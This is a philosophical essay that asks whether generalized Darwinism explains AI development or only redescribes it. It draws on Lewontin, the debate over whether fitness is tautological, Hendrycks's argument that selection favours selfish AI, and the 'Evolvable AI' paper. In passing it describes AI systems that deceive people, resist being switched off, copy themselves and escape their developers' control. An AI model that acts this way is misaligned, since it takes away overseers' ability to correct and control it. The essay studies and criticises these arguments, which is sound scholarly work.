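# Does Generalized Darwinism Explain How AI Changes, or Only Redescribe It?

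## The Darwinian argument about AI

Generalized Darwinism is the view that variation, inheritance and selection describe change in any population of varied entities, living or not. Economists have used it to study firms, and students of culture to study customs and ideas. Some writers on AI risk now apply it to AI systems. They argue that these systems differ from one another, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some spread further than others. They conclude that natural selection acts on AI systems and, since it tends to produce selfish organisms, that it will tend to produce selfish, deceptive or power-seeking AI.

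If the argument is right, the danger does not depend on any particular mistake by an engineer. But the argument could fail even if each step is true, because it might add nothing to what anyone can learn by watching companies compete and engineers design. Critics have made the same complaint about generalized Darwinism in the social sciences.

### Natural selection without biology

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) gave the best-known short statement of what natural selection needs. He reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in fitness (inheritance). Fitness means an entity's expected success in persisting or multiplying. While all three principles hold, the population will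 change. Selection is this kind of change, in which the make-up of the population shifts because some variants' traits lead them to persist or multiply more than others.

Lewontin's third principle was slightly too strict, since it required fitness itself to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why it is enough for a trait that affects fitness to be heritable. If tall people have more children than short people and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have.

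None of this mentions genes, or even organisms. One of Lewontin's examples was a test-tube experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the mixture contained a substance that slows copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and one mutant took 2.0 minutes. With equal starting numbers and unlimited supplies, that mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

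Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and added that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. He also warned that biologists had plenty of theory about selection among things other than individual organisms, but almost no direct evidence for it.

Generalized Darwinism extends Darwin's scheme to things that people make and do, such as firms and ideas. Its supporters hold that variation, inheritance and selection occur among these things in some form, and that the details have to come from studying each case. They need not hold that firms or ideas have anything like genes.

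Godfrey-Smith points out that variation does not have to be random. Selection can also act on changes that somebody made on purpose, though it may then explain less of the outcome. He adds that biologists have no theoretical need to separate natural selection from the artificial selection that breeders practise. Both points matter for AI because its engineers make changes on purpose and choose among the results.

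### How AI models are made and replaced

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), is a very large set of numbers. The developer's researchers choose the model's design, its training data and how much computing power to use. A training program then adjusts the numbers step by step until the model predicts text well. In further rounds, the developer rewards answers that people rate highly or solutions that a computer can check. The program makes each adjustment, but staff decide what it rewards and which of several candidate models to keep.

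Once a model exists, copying it is easy. The developer runs as many identical copies in data centres as customers will pay for. Its managers decide when to release the model, usually after safety tests. Customers decide which model to use, and often add their own instructions and tools. Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with the right hardware copy and alter the model without asking.

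The developer normally also decides when to retire a model, withdrawing it when a newer one makes it not worth running. The newer model may start from the old model's weights, start from scratch with much of the same code and data, or learn from the old model's outputs. A lineage is a line of models in which each derives from an earlier one by further training, copying or redesign.

### Hendrycks's argument

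Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gave the Darwinian warning its most influential form in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he argues from two premises.

The first premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to give rise to selfish behaviour. Behaviour is selfish in this sense if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers then become ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become less common. Hendrycks applies the word broadly enough that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, and so is an AI that helps other AIs but not humans.

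Hendrycks reviews the main reasons animals cooperate to see whether any would protect people. Animals return favours, but humans may have little to offer an AI that surpasses them at everything. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI has far more in common with other AIs than with any human. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs may do better without human members. Hendrycks places more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that punish bad behaviour, but expects competition to erode all of them.

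The second premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks first argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because an army, a corporation and a private person will want different AI agents. They will show inheritance, which he calls retention, because developers copy and modify models and reuse successful designs and data. He counts any similarity between one version and the next as retention, even without reproduction. AIs will differ in fitness because people will adopt some more widely than others, and because those that are awkward to switch off will tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off.

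Meeting the conditions shows only that selection is present. Hendrycks uses competition among companies and militaries to argue that it may dominate. In his fictional scenario, a company's staff check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save money after months without a correction. Later they give the AI broad goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business. Some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to win. For militaries, Hendrycks imagines leaders who may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they see a 100% chance of losing the war without them.

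Hendrycks also sees signs in the history of game-playing programs that competition for performance has been eroding safety for some time. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go two decades later, was more capable but much harder to inspect.

Humans make all the choices in these stories, but Hendrycks finds the line between artificial and natural selection unhelpful. He argues in an appendix that the people nominally in charge often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. In his view, making an AI more competitive is easily read as natural selection, and nearly all industrial AI development proceeds that way. He allows that worldwide coordination could remove the competition and the pressure it creates.

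Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, though his confidence varies. In his 2023 paper, he writes that selection "may be" dominant and that selfish AI is likely. In his 2024 lecture slides under the same title, he writes that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection will dominate. In both, he treats the presence of selection as settled and only its intensity as open. Intensity depends on how quickly AIs change, how much they vary and how hard their makers compete. He regards this argument as an advance on earlier ones about AI risk, many of which required some flaw in training to give an AI dangerous goals.

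### Evolvable AI

Three years later the argument appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), one of the most prominent scientific journals. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from existing trends, including automated searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves. They suggest the result could be a major evolutionary transition, a change in the units that evolve, like the one from single cells to many-celled organisms.

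The most relevant contribution here is a distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" settings. In a breeder setting, humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, as when a developer generates a hundred variants of a prompt, scores them, keeps the best ten and varies those again. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. For example, a program could copy itself from machine to machine with small changes, and the versions that seized the most computing time would leave the most copies without anyone choosing them. Müller and colleagues report that selfish replication of this kind reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception in digital evolution experiments, even in very simple systems.

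Hendrycks does not make this distinction in his main argument. He counts it as natural selection when a company picks its most profitable model under pressure from rivals. Under the PNAS scheme, that company is still a breeder as long as it decides which models get copied.

Müller and colleagues do not regard breeding as safe, however. When the paper appeared, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gave one reason in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers bred cattle and crops for traits that did not affect their ability to control them, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. The institute added that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

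Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) gave a further reason in July 2026, in *Reply to Boudry*, after the philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the paper overstated how near the danger is. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in testing. They also describe how an AI could move from one setting to the other. An AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, may use it to acquire the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and so escapes the breeder's control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so, but concede that this behaviour is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

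A regulator who wanted to use the distinction would need to know when a system had crossed from one setting to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose looking for five properties:

- the system can start new copies of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- something varies them, such as rewriting or further training;
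- something selects among them, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid detection;
- the system can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or rented computers.

The first four roughly restate Lewontin's general conditions on populations in engineering terms, so an inspector could check them in a particular product.

### Explaining and redescribing

Suppose five bakeries open on a street near a railway station. Ten years later two remain, and both start selling at six in the morning. Saying that the fittest bakeries survived only redescribes what happened, because "fittest" here just means "still there", and the same could be said of any two survivors.

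Suppose that commuters buy their bread before seven, that no bakery ever changed its hours, and that the bakeries opening at eight lost those customers and went out of business. This explains why the remaining bakeries open early, because it identifies a trait and the reason it mattered. It also implies that opening early would have brought no such advantage on a street without commuters.

The same difference can separate a good Darwinian claim about AI from an empty one. Three tests help to tell them apart.

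1. *Does the claim rule anything out?* The story about commuters would fail if the late-opening bakeries had done just as well. Someone who holds that selection favours deceptive AI should likewise be able to name a finding that would count against it, such as honest models steadily taking users from deceptive ones.

2. *Does selection do the causal work?* Perhaps no bakery closed because of its hours. All five bakers may have noticed the queues and started opening earlier, and three of them later retired. The street would look exactly the same, but the bakers' decisions would have produced the early hours. A trait can become common among AI models because customers abandon the models that lack it, or because developers train it into every model they make. Only the first of these is selection among models.

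3. *Does it add to the incentive account?* An incentive account explains behaviour by what actors gain from it and expect from their rivals, with no appeal to selection. Anyone who knew that commuters pay for early bread, and that bakers want to earn a living, could have predicted the early hours without studying a single closure. Selection would add something if the surviving bakers had opened early out of mere habit, with no idea that it was keeping them in business. When a company cuts back its oversight of AI because its rivals have done so, the incentive account already covers the case. A Darwinian account has to predict something more, for example the spread of a trait that no developer or customer wanted or foresaw.

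## Fitness and the charge of tautology

Biologists faced the problem of the surviving bakeries long before anyone applied Darwin to AI. In 1864 the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and opponents have long asked how to tell which organisms are the fittest. If they are simply the ones that survive, then "the fittest survive" means that the survivors survive. Modern biologists consider reproduction as well as survival, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains why the objection still applies. If fitness is just the rate of reproduction, the theory's central principle is that organisms with higher rates of reproduction leave more offspring.

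A sentence like this is a tautology, true because of what its words mean. No observation could contradict it, so it cannot explain any observation, such as why giraffes have long necks rather than short ones.

Some biologists invited the charge of tautology by defining fitness by reproduction. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). Biologists defined fitness this way because they can count offspring but have no general way to measure how well a body suits its surroundings.

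### Popper and the bacteria on Mars

The philosopher of science Karl Popper was the objection's most famous supporter. He held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. In his 1974 autobiography, he wrote that Darwinism hardly meets this standard and called it a metaphysical research programme, meaning a framework that guides scientists towards problems and solutions but that they cannot properly test.

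Popper asked readers to suppose that life on Mars consisted of three species of bacteria. This looks like evidence against Darwinism, which seems to suggest that life will branch into a great variety of forms. But a Darwinian could reply that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and could give the same reply if there were one species or none. To rule out this reply, biologists would have to measure adaptation separately from survival. Popper thought this very difficult, so he called the theory "almost tautological".

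In 1978 Popper said that he had changed his mind, and later writers often describe this as a retraction. Dolbeault (2024) argues in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* that Popper withdrew very little. The version of the theory that Popper now called testable leaves out sexual selection, the advantage that comes from success in getting mates. He judged this narrow version false, because sexual selection does occur. He still thought the broad version, which counts sexual selection as part of natural selection, was hard to test. Biologists today hold the broad version, so if Dolbeault is right, Popper never dropped his charge against the theory they use. He did not mean the charge as an insult, since he thought the theory helped greatly in explaining, for example, how bacteria adapt to penicillin.

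Meanwhile, biologists had taken up the dispute in their own journals. In *Tautology in Evolution and Ecology* (1976), the ecologist Robert Henry Peters argued that natural selection and several principles of ecology make no testable predictions. The botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins defended evolutionary theory in the same journal a year later.

### Expected and actual success

The best-known reply to the objection begins with identical twins. Lightning kills one, and the other raises a large family. The twins have the same bodies and live in the same place, so it seems wrong to call the survivor fitter rather than luckier.

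The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the twins in 1959. In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty defended a definition of fitness that fits the case, as Robert Brandon had done in 1978. This definition, called the propensity interpretation, treats fitness as an organism's probabilistic tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment. Fitness is therefore the organism's expected success rather than its actual success. Fragility is a similar property, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

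Once fitness and outcome are different things, fitness can help explain the outcome. The definition also leaves room for drift, which is change in a population by chance alone.

This reply does not stop the slogan from being a tautology, however, because "The fitter organism will probably leave more offspring" still follows from what "fitter" means. The reply works better for particular claims. "Bacteria with this gene have a higher expected number of descendants in penicillin than bacteria without it" is a claim about fitness in the new sense, and an experiment could show it to be false. Even then, explaining the difference requires finding out what the gene does. *Fitness as a Function* compares fitness with solubility, a tendency to dissolve that hardly explains why something dissolved and at best points to an explanation.

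The twins may also matter less than philosophers have assumed. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that evolutionary theory need not settle whether they were equally fit, because it is about the fitness of traits, not of individuals. The same focus on traits is useful for studying AI, because a single chatbot that takes over a market may have just been lucky. A trait that many successful chatbots share, and many failed ones lack, is better evidence of fitness.

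### What counts as expected success

"Expected" here means the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) gives examples in which this average is misleading. If a population of ten has a 50% chance of tripling each year and a 50% chance of dying out, then after three years it has a one-in-eight chance of numbering 270 and a seven-in-eight chance of being extinct. Its expected size is 33.75, more than three times its starting size, even though it will probably be extinct.

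Variation in the number of offspring can matter even when no line dies out. Suppose one organism has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. If parents die after breeding and their offspring reproduce in the same pattern, the steady organism has 1,024 living descendants after ten years and the erratic one has 243, because every two years the steady line multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the erratic line by only three (1 × 3).

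Sometimes the size of the whole population matters too. Imagine four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two of them always have two calves each, while each of the others has one or three on the toss of a coin. All four average two calves, but the expected share of the coin-tossing type in the next generation is about 48%, not 50%. The biologist John Gillespie worked out that in cases like this a trait's fitness is roughly

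mean number of offspring − (variance in that number ÷ population size).

The penalty almost disappears in a herd of thousands. Because the cows do not affect one another, a quantity that depends on herd size is hard to regard as a propensity of the individual cow. Sober concludes that fitness is not always a propensity of the individual.

The right time span for measuring fitness also varies. A mother with five sons and five daughters has as many offspring as a mother with ten daughters. But if males are scarce in the population, the average son will father more young than the average daughter will bear, so the first mother will have more grandchildren, which a count of offspring alone would miss. Over longer periods, a trait that leads at first may later die out.

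Brandon dealt with these complications by leaving a blank in his definition: expected offspring minus some function of the variance, to be filled in case by case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey later proposed a general formula,

F = exp( lim (1/t) · E[ln N(t)] ) as t grows without limit,

where N(t) is the number of descendants after t generations and E is the expected value. In words, F is the long-run growth factor per generation. Averaging the logarithm, rather than the number itself, gives heavy weight to the chance of being wiped out. A parent that always has exactly one offspring gets a fitness of 1. A parent with even chances of none or two gets 0, because its line is almost certain to end eventually. The formula needs some conditions to work, for instance that the population does not fluctuate chaotically.

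The choice of fitness measure can reverse a conclusion about which AI traits selection favours. Suppose that each year a reckless developer's model line has an even chance of tripling its users or losing them all in a scandal, while a cautious developer's line keeps the same number. Recklessness is fitter by expected number of users. But a reckless line has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years, so caution is fitter by ten-year survival. The claim that selection favours recklessness is therefore incomplete without a measure and a time period.

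It is also hard to infer fitness from offspring counts alone. Suppose past counts suggest that type A leaves seven offspring for every three that type B leaves, but this year they leave equal numbers. Perhaps B was lucky this year, or perhaps the two were equally fit all along and A was lucky before. More counts from earlier years wouldn't settle the question, because luck could have affected them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists need some knowledge of fitness that does not come from counting offspring. They have to look at how an organism's traits help it deal with its environment.

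### Source laws and consequence laws

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober distinguished source laws from consequence laws, which discussions of "fitness" often confuse. Newton's law of gravitation is a source law because it gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. His second law of motion is a consequence law because it gives a body's acceleration once the force on it is known, whatever the source of that force. In evolutionary theory, a source law would explain why a trait is fit, while a consequence law describes how a population will change, given the fitnesses.

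Sober's example in *Models of Cultural Evolution* is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies of the gene are anaemic, and people with none lack protection against malaria. People with one copy are protected and have little or no anaemia, so they are the fittest where malaria is common. Whenever the one-copy type is fittest, selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population. If, say, the fitnesses were 0.9 for no copies, 1 for one copy and 0.2 for two, and mating were random, the sickle-cell version would settle at one ninth of the total (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8)). The same calculation would apply to a fruit-fly gene whose one-copy carriers tolerate a wider range of temperatures. Because the arithmetic does not involve malaria or temperature, a biologist who knew only the arithmetic could not tell the two cases apart.

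Consequence laws can be true by mathematics alone and still be useful. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness*, gives the example of a theorem by R. A. Fisher that relates the rate at which fitness increases to the amount of heritable variation in fitness. When its conditions are fully stated, the theorem is a mathematical truth, and biologists can use it to predict how certain populations will change. The Price equation is also a mathematical truth. It is an identity that splits the change in a trait's average value in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to change between parent and offspring. A tautology becomes a problem only when somebody offers it as the reason one trait did better than another.

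Sober complains that Darwinian models of culture describe the consequences of differences in fitness but leave out their sources. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, for example, modeled the fall in European birth rates that began in the nineteenth century. In Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to about two. In biological terms, the new habit was far less fit than the old one. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, three generations would have produced 8 descendants with the small-family habit for every 125 with the large-family habit, starting from equal numbers. The small-family habit could spread only if women also learned from other women and found small families attractive even while few people had them.

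This result rules out one way the habit might have spread. But the model assumes that small families were attractive. As Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman recognise, it does not explain why educated Italian women came to want them, or why poorer women followed. Historians want to know those reasons, and they can usually work out for themselves that an attractive idea will spread. Sober makes the same point in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* about models in which scientific theories compete like organisms. Sober finds it "harmless to agree that fitter theories spread", but the question is what makes a theory fitter.

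He grants that historians would need the modellers' mathematics, but only if their rough guesses about how ideas spread turned out to be wrong in important cases.

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are the usual starting point for Darwinism outside biology, but he became a harsher critic of it than Sober. In *Does Culture Evolve?*, Fracchia and Lewontin ask how anyone could explain why English replaced German and French as the language of international science without mentioning the Nazi persecution of Jews, industrial output and military power in the Cold War. These are all sources of English's advantage, and a model in which English was simply the fitter language would leave them out.

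### Rewriting an empty claim about AI

The same questions apply to the claim that the AI models that spread will be those best at spreading. If honest models come to dominate, they were best at spreading, and the same is true of deceptive ones. If governments ban every model but one, that one was best at spreading under a ban. Every outcome fits, as with Popper's bacteria. Replacing "best at spreading" with "most likely to spread" allows for luck, but still doesn't help predict what the successful models will be like.

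Adding numbers does not help by itself. If two models start with equal use, and one grows by 10% a month and the other by 5%, the faster one will have about 64% of their combined use after a year. This is correct, but it follows from a consequence law that contains nothing about AI and would apply equally to two brands of shampoo.

To turn the sentence into a claim that could be wrong, its author has to name a trait, a population, a measure of spread and a reason, all before looking at the results. For example:

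> One app lets its users switch freely between chatbots. Over the next six months, the chatbots that more often agree with users' mistaken statements will gain a larger share of the app's conversations than equally capable and equally priced rivals, because people return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

Suppose the app offers forty chatbots. Researchers give each one the same 500 mistaken statements and record how often it agrees. Six months later, they compare the changes in share, allowing for ability and price. If the agreeable chatbots gain no more than the others, the claim is false. That could easily happen, since people who use a chatbot for work may prefer one that catches their mistakes.

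The explanation can be wrong even if the prediction about market share is right. The agreeable chatbots might gain users even though people they agreed with came back no more often than people they corrected. Perhaps they also happened to answer faster.

Each of these details keeps the claim from becoming empty again. The researchers measure agreement by testing the chatbots, because inferring it from popularity would make the claim circular. They use forty chatbots because with two, a supporter could blame a failed prediction on bad luck, like the lightning. They fix the reason and the time span beforehand to prevent a habit that Fracchia and Lewontin describe among students of cultural evolution, who adjust a model after each failed prediction until it fits. A supporter would be doing the same thing by deciding after six months that the test needed five years.

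Hendrycks's premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour risks being a tautology, because he calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Without the part about others, "selection favours selfish AI" means only that selection favours AI that helps its own information to spread, which is true by definition. Including that part makes the premise a substantial claim that AIs will often spread further by harming or displacing people than by serving them. That claim needs support from outside the definition, such as the money that companies in his scenario save by dropping their checks on AI.

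His remark that AIs which are awkward to switch off will outlast the others can be read in the same two ways. If "awkward to switch off" only means that people seldom switch them off, the remark is a tautology. But if it means, for example, that a company could not pay its staff without the AI, the remark is testable, because an investigator could check whether companies keep such systems longer.

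The HUN-REN institute warns that any imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever evades it. This warning is a consequence law, and it gives regulators a reason to take small failures of control seriously, because whatever escapes can multiply. But they cannot predict from it whether the result will be a deceptive AI or one small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

The tautology objection does not apply to the digital evolution experiments that Müller and colleagues cite. Those experiments could have produced programs that merely copied themselves faster, but they repeatedly produced cheats and parasites. It remains open whether the same traits would be an advantage among commercial AI models, where people still decide which ones to copy.

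## Generalized Darwinism and the charge that it is empty

Even if biologists can define fitness without circularity, anyone who applies Darwin's scheme to firms or AI systems still has to show that it is worth applying. Evolutionary economists have argued about this since the early 2000s. Few critics deny that firms differ, that they keep old habits, or that some outlast others, but they complain that hardly anything follows from these facts.

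### A generalization, not an analogy

The view got its name from Hodgson and Knudsen's *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006). They start by describing a complex population system, which contains entities that are similar but not identical. Each entity needs materials and energy to keep going, but cannot reach everything it needs at once. Each can also retain solutions to its problems and pass them on. Biological species fit this description. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that business firms do too, as would the self-replicating machines that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined.

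Anyone who wants to explain how such a system changes has to say where new variety comes from, how useful solutions survive from one period to the next, and why some entities last longer, or leave more copies, than others. These answers are accounts of variation, inheritance and selection, so Hodgson and Knudsen regard the three principles as unavoidable. They also call the principles "necessary but not sufficient". Selection alone cannot explain why some birds are dull and others colourful, so a biologist has to add a further theory, such as camouflage for the dull birds and competition for mates for the colourful ones. Economists also need auxiliary theories of their own.

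Two years later Hodgson, Knudsen and four allies answered their critics in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008). They insist that they are generalizing, not drawing an analogy. An analogy takes one domain as the model for another. The Phillips Machine, for example, used water running through transparent tubes to simulate money flowing through an economy, and it misleads wherever money behaves unlike water. A generalization picks out what very different things have in common, as the laws of motion do for planets and billiard balls. The fact that firms lack DNA is therefore no objection. Biologists themselves need principles broad enough to cover both genes and prions, misfolded proteins that spread by making other proteins misfold.

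This defence supports looking for variation, inheritance and selection among AI systems, but not expecting the same results as in biology. The three principles hold both for species that care for strangers' young and for species that kill them. When Hendrycks argues from lions that kill cubs to AIs that displace people, he needs evidence that conditions like those that favoured killing in lions also exist for AI.

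### Intention and learning

The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes think the Darwinian principles miss what drives economic change. Natural selection gave people the ability to learn, imagine and plan. Since then, in their view, economies have changed mainly because people use those abilities to come up with new ideas and learn them from each other. For example, if every AI developer read the same paper and adopted its training method within a month, all their models could improve without any of them taking users from another.

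Hodgson and Knudsen reply that intentions have causes too, and that a complete explanation would include those causes. They see no conflict between Darwinism and foresight, since Darwin credited even quite simple animals with a little reason. They also reject the claim that deliberate choice replaces selection, because their definition of selection, like Godfrey-Smith's, covers breeders' choices as well as natural selection. Finally, they distinguish inventing something from finding out whether it works. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, they argue that nobody can know beforehand how a true novelty will fare, so even the most careful inventor is partly blind.

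Campbell's point works well for inventions that nobody understands yet, but less well where designers can predict the result. AI developers often try a method on small models before they pay for a large one. Hodgson and Knudsen could call those trials selection too, but it would be selection among methods inside one company, which is very different from natural selection among AIs.

In a footnote, Aldrich and colleagues make a larger concession. They translate Witt and Cordes's view into the terms of the Price equation, as the claim that change within the members of a population matters more than selection among them. They accept that this could be true, and call it a matter for empirical enquiry and "not a test of the principles of generalized Darwinism". But if the principles would still hold in an industry where learning accounted for 99% of the change, their truth is no evidence that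 selection matters there. Nearly everything of interest would then depend on the intensity of selection, which Hendrycks leaves open.

### How much content is left

The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen made the charge of emptiness most directly, in 2008. Whenever a critic points to a difference between firms and organisms, Hodgson and Knudsen answer that their principles are too abstract for the difference to matter. Vromen thinks this defence leaves the principles with almost no content.

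Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, call generalized Darwinism "both restrictive and empty". They find it empty because Darwinism in biology is a detailed body of theory, and the three principles are only its outline. The history of biology supports this. Around 1900 many of Darwin's opponents also accepted variation, inheritance and some role for selection. They included saltationists, who believed that new kinds of organism appear in sudden leaps, and supporters of orthogenesis, who believed that internal constraints push species in fixed directions. They disagreed with the Darwinians about how variation arises and how much selection does with it. Levit and colleagues find generalized Darwinism restrictive because its supporters dismiss leaps and built-in directions without checking whether these ideas fit economic change.

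Both complaints can be right if the principles rule out very little but still influence what researchers look for. Otherwise they seem to conflict, since principles that everyone accepts can hardly exclude anyone. Suppose every developer doubles the computing power it uses for each new model, and all the models improve together. A researcher who looked only for winners and losers among models could miss the main cause of the improvement. Callebaut (2011) has a related worry, that economists would learn more from recent advances in biology than from a generalized version of mid-twentieth-century Darwinism.

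Aldrich and colleagues answer that a theory can be insufficient without being false. They add that writers who use the framework must say which units they mean and look at where those units came from. This is a benefit, though a careful historian would do both without it.

Stoelhorst (2008) offers a more specific defence in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*. Stoelhorst agrees that "change over time" is too vague to explain, but argues that Darwinism explains how things come to fit their surroundings, how variety arises from common origins, and how complex adaptations build up. To explain fit, a theorist must identify a feedback loop. The bakeries near the station can illustrate the three conditions for such a loop, which Stoelhorst takes from the social theorist Jon Elster: opening early brings in commuters, their custom benefits the bakery, and their money keeps it in business,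 so that early opening persists.

Stoelhorst leaves out two of Elster's conditions, that nobody intended the benefit and that those who enjoy it do not recognise where it comes from. Without them, a baker who opens early because she has counted the queue also qualifies, though selection adds nothing to the explanation her reasons already give. Writers on AI who want a Darwinian explanation that goes beyond incentives should restore both conditions. They could try to show, for example, that a company kept a model because it was profitable, that it was profitable because it flattered users, and that nobody at the company knew about the flattery.

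Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, raise a problem about populations. Biologists group animals into one population because they breed with one another, however odd an individual may be. Hodgson and his colleagues instead group firms by shared traits. A firm with a radically new trait would then fall outside the population, so evolution within the population could never produce a new kind of firm. In the same way, a population defined as "large language models" could never evolve into anything else. Grouping models by lineage avoids this problem, but lineages become unclear when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

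Scholz and Reydon place the burden of proof on those who say that change outside biology is Darwinian, and ask them for fully worked examples. That seems fair, because the framework's supporters are making the positive claim.

### Evolving and having a history

Fracchia and Lewontin's complaint about calling English the fitter language is part of a wider challenge. They ask what we gain by saying that culture evolves rather than that it has a history.

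In *Culture does evolve*, the sociologist W. G. Runciman (2005) denies that selection is a borrowed metaphor when applied to culture. People pass on information by imitation and learning, and versions of it differ, compete and affect what people do. Genes are passed on by another mechanism, but in Runciman's view the underlying process is the same. He also denies that cultural evolution implies progress through fixed stages. Biologists cannot predict a species' future from laws of development. They combine general theory with the study of unique events, and students of culture can do the same.

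Runciman answers the charge of metaphor well, but a description can be literally true and still explain nothing. For example, every scientist who switched to English obeyed the law of conservation of energy, but historians of the language don't need to mention it. Fracchia and Lewontin were not persuaded. In a further reply, Runciman said they had ignored his best illustration, evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what others do. He also acknowledged that it was too soon to say how much selectionist theory could contribute to the study of human behaviour.

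One sign of a fruitful theory is that people use it to calculate things. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle remarks in *Hanging on to the Edges* that after some forty years of ideas about cultural evolution, journals of sociology and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness, the way journals of evolutionary biology are full of calculations of genetic fitness. He mentions that the ideas may be right and just need more time.

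### Improvement without selection

Some supporters make a bolder claim, known as Universal Darwinism, that only selection can produce a good fit between a thing and its surroundings. If so, we can infer from any well-designed tool that selection was at work somewhere. Hodgson and Knudsen come close to this claim when they argue that no other general theory explains adaptation.

The philosopher of science Tim Lewens, in *Cultural Selection* (2024), argues that culture can improve without cultural selection. Imagine two ways of building a kayak, A and B, whose users are equally respected and attract the same number of learners. B is the more sensible method, so its steps are easier to understand and remember, and more learners end up using it. Later C replaces B in the same way, then D replaces C, and the kayaks keep getting better.

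Whether the kayak case is selection depends on the definition. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution, use the term only when a trait helps the people who have it attract more learners. They call the kayak case biased transmission. They base this distinction on one in biology. If fast deer escape predators and leave more young than slow deer, selection makes the herd faster. If fast and slow deer leave equally many young, but a quirk of inheritance makes most of the young fast, the herd gets faster without selection. Alex Mesoudi, another researcher in the field, counts the kayak case as selection because the better method spreads.

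Lewens accepts that different definitions suit different purposes, provided that writers say which one they are using. Darwin used selection sparingly. In *The Descent of Man*, he used it to explain the first moral instincts and the success of cooperative tribes, but he explained the later improvement of moral rules through language, experience and reasoning.

Universal Darwinists need to account for inventors who succeed by insight. Kayak builders, for example, don't try random heaps of skin and bone, because they know roughly what will float. Campbell replied that this knowledge must itself have come from blind trial and error at some point. As Lewens observes, this reply makes selection part of the background to the invention. The reply may be true, but it would not help explain why a particular kayak has a narrow hull.

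The choice of definition matters for AI. Learners who pick the better kayak get what they want, so this process gives no reason to expect kayaks that harm their owners. Selection gives us reason to expect selfish or deceptive AI only if traits spread whether or not anyone wants them. Showing that AI systems undergo selection in Mesoudi's broad sense is therefore not enough to justify that expectation.

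### Four things called selection

People who work with AI use "selection" for processes that have little in common. Four of them can be checked against the definition Aldrich and colleagues adopt. Under this definition, selection starts with one set of entities and ends with another. Every member of the later set resembles some member of the earlier one, and how common each kind is in the later set depends on its traits and the environment. Changes due to chance do not count as selection.

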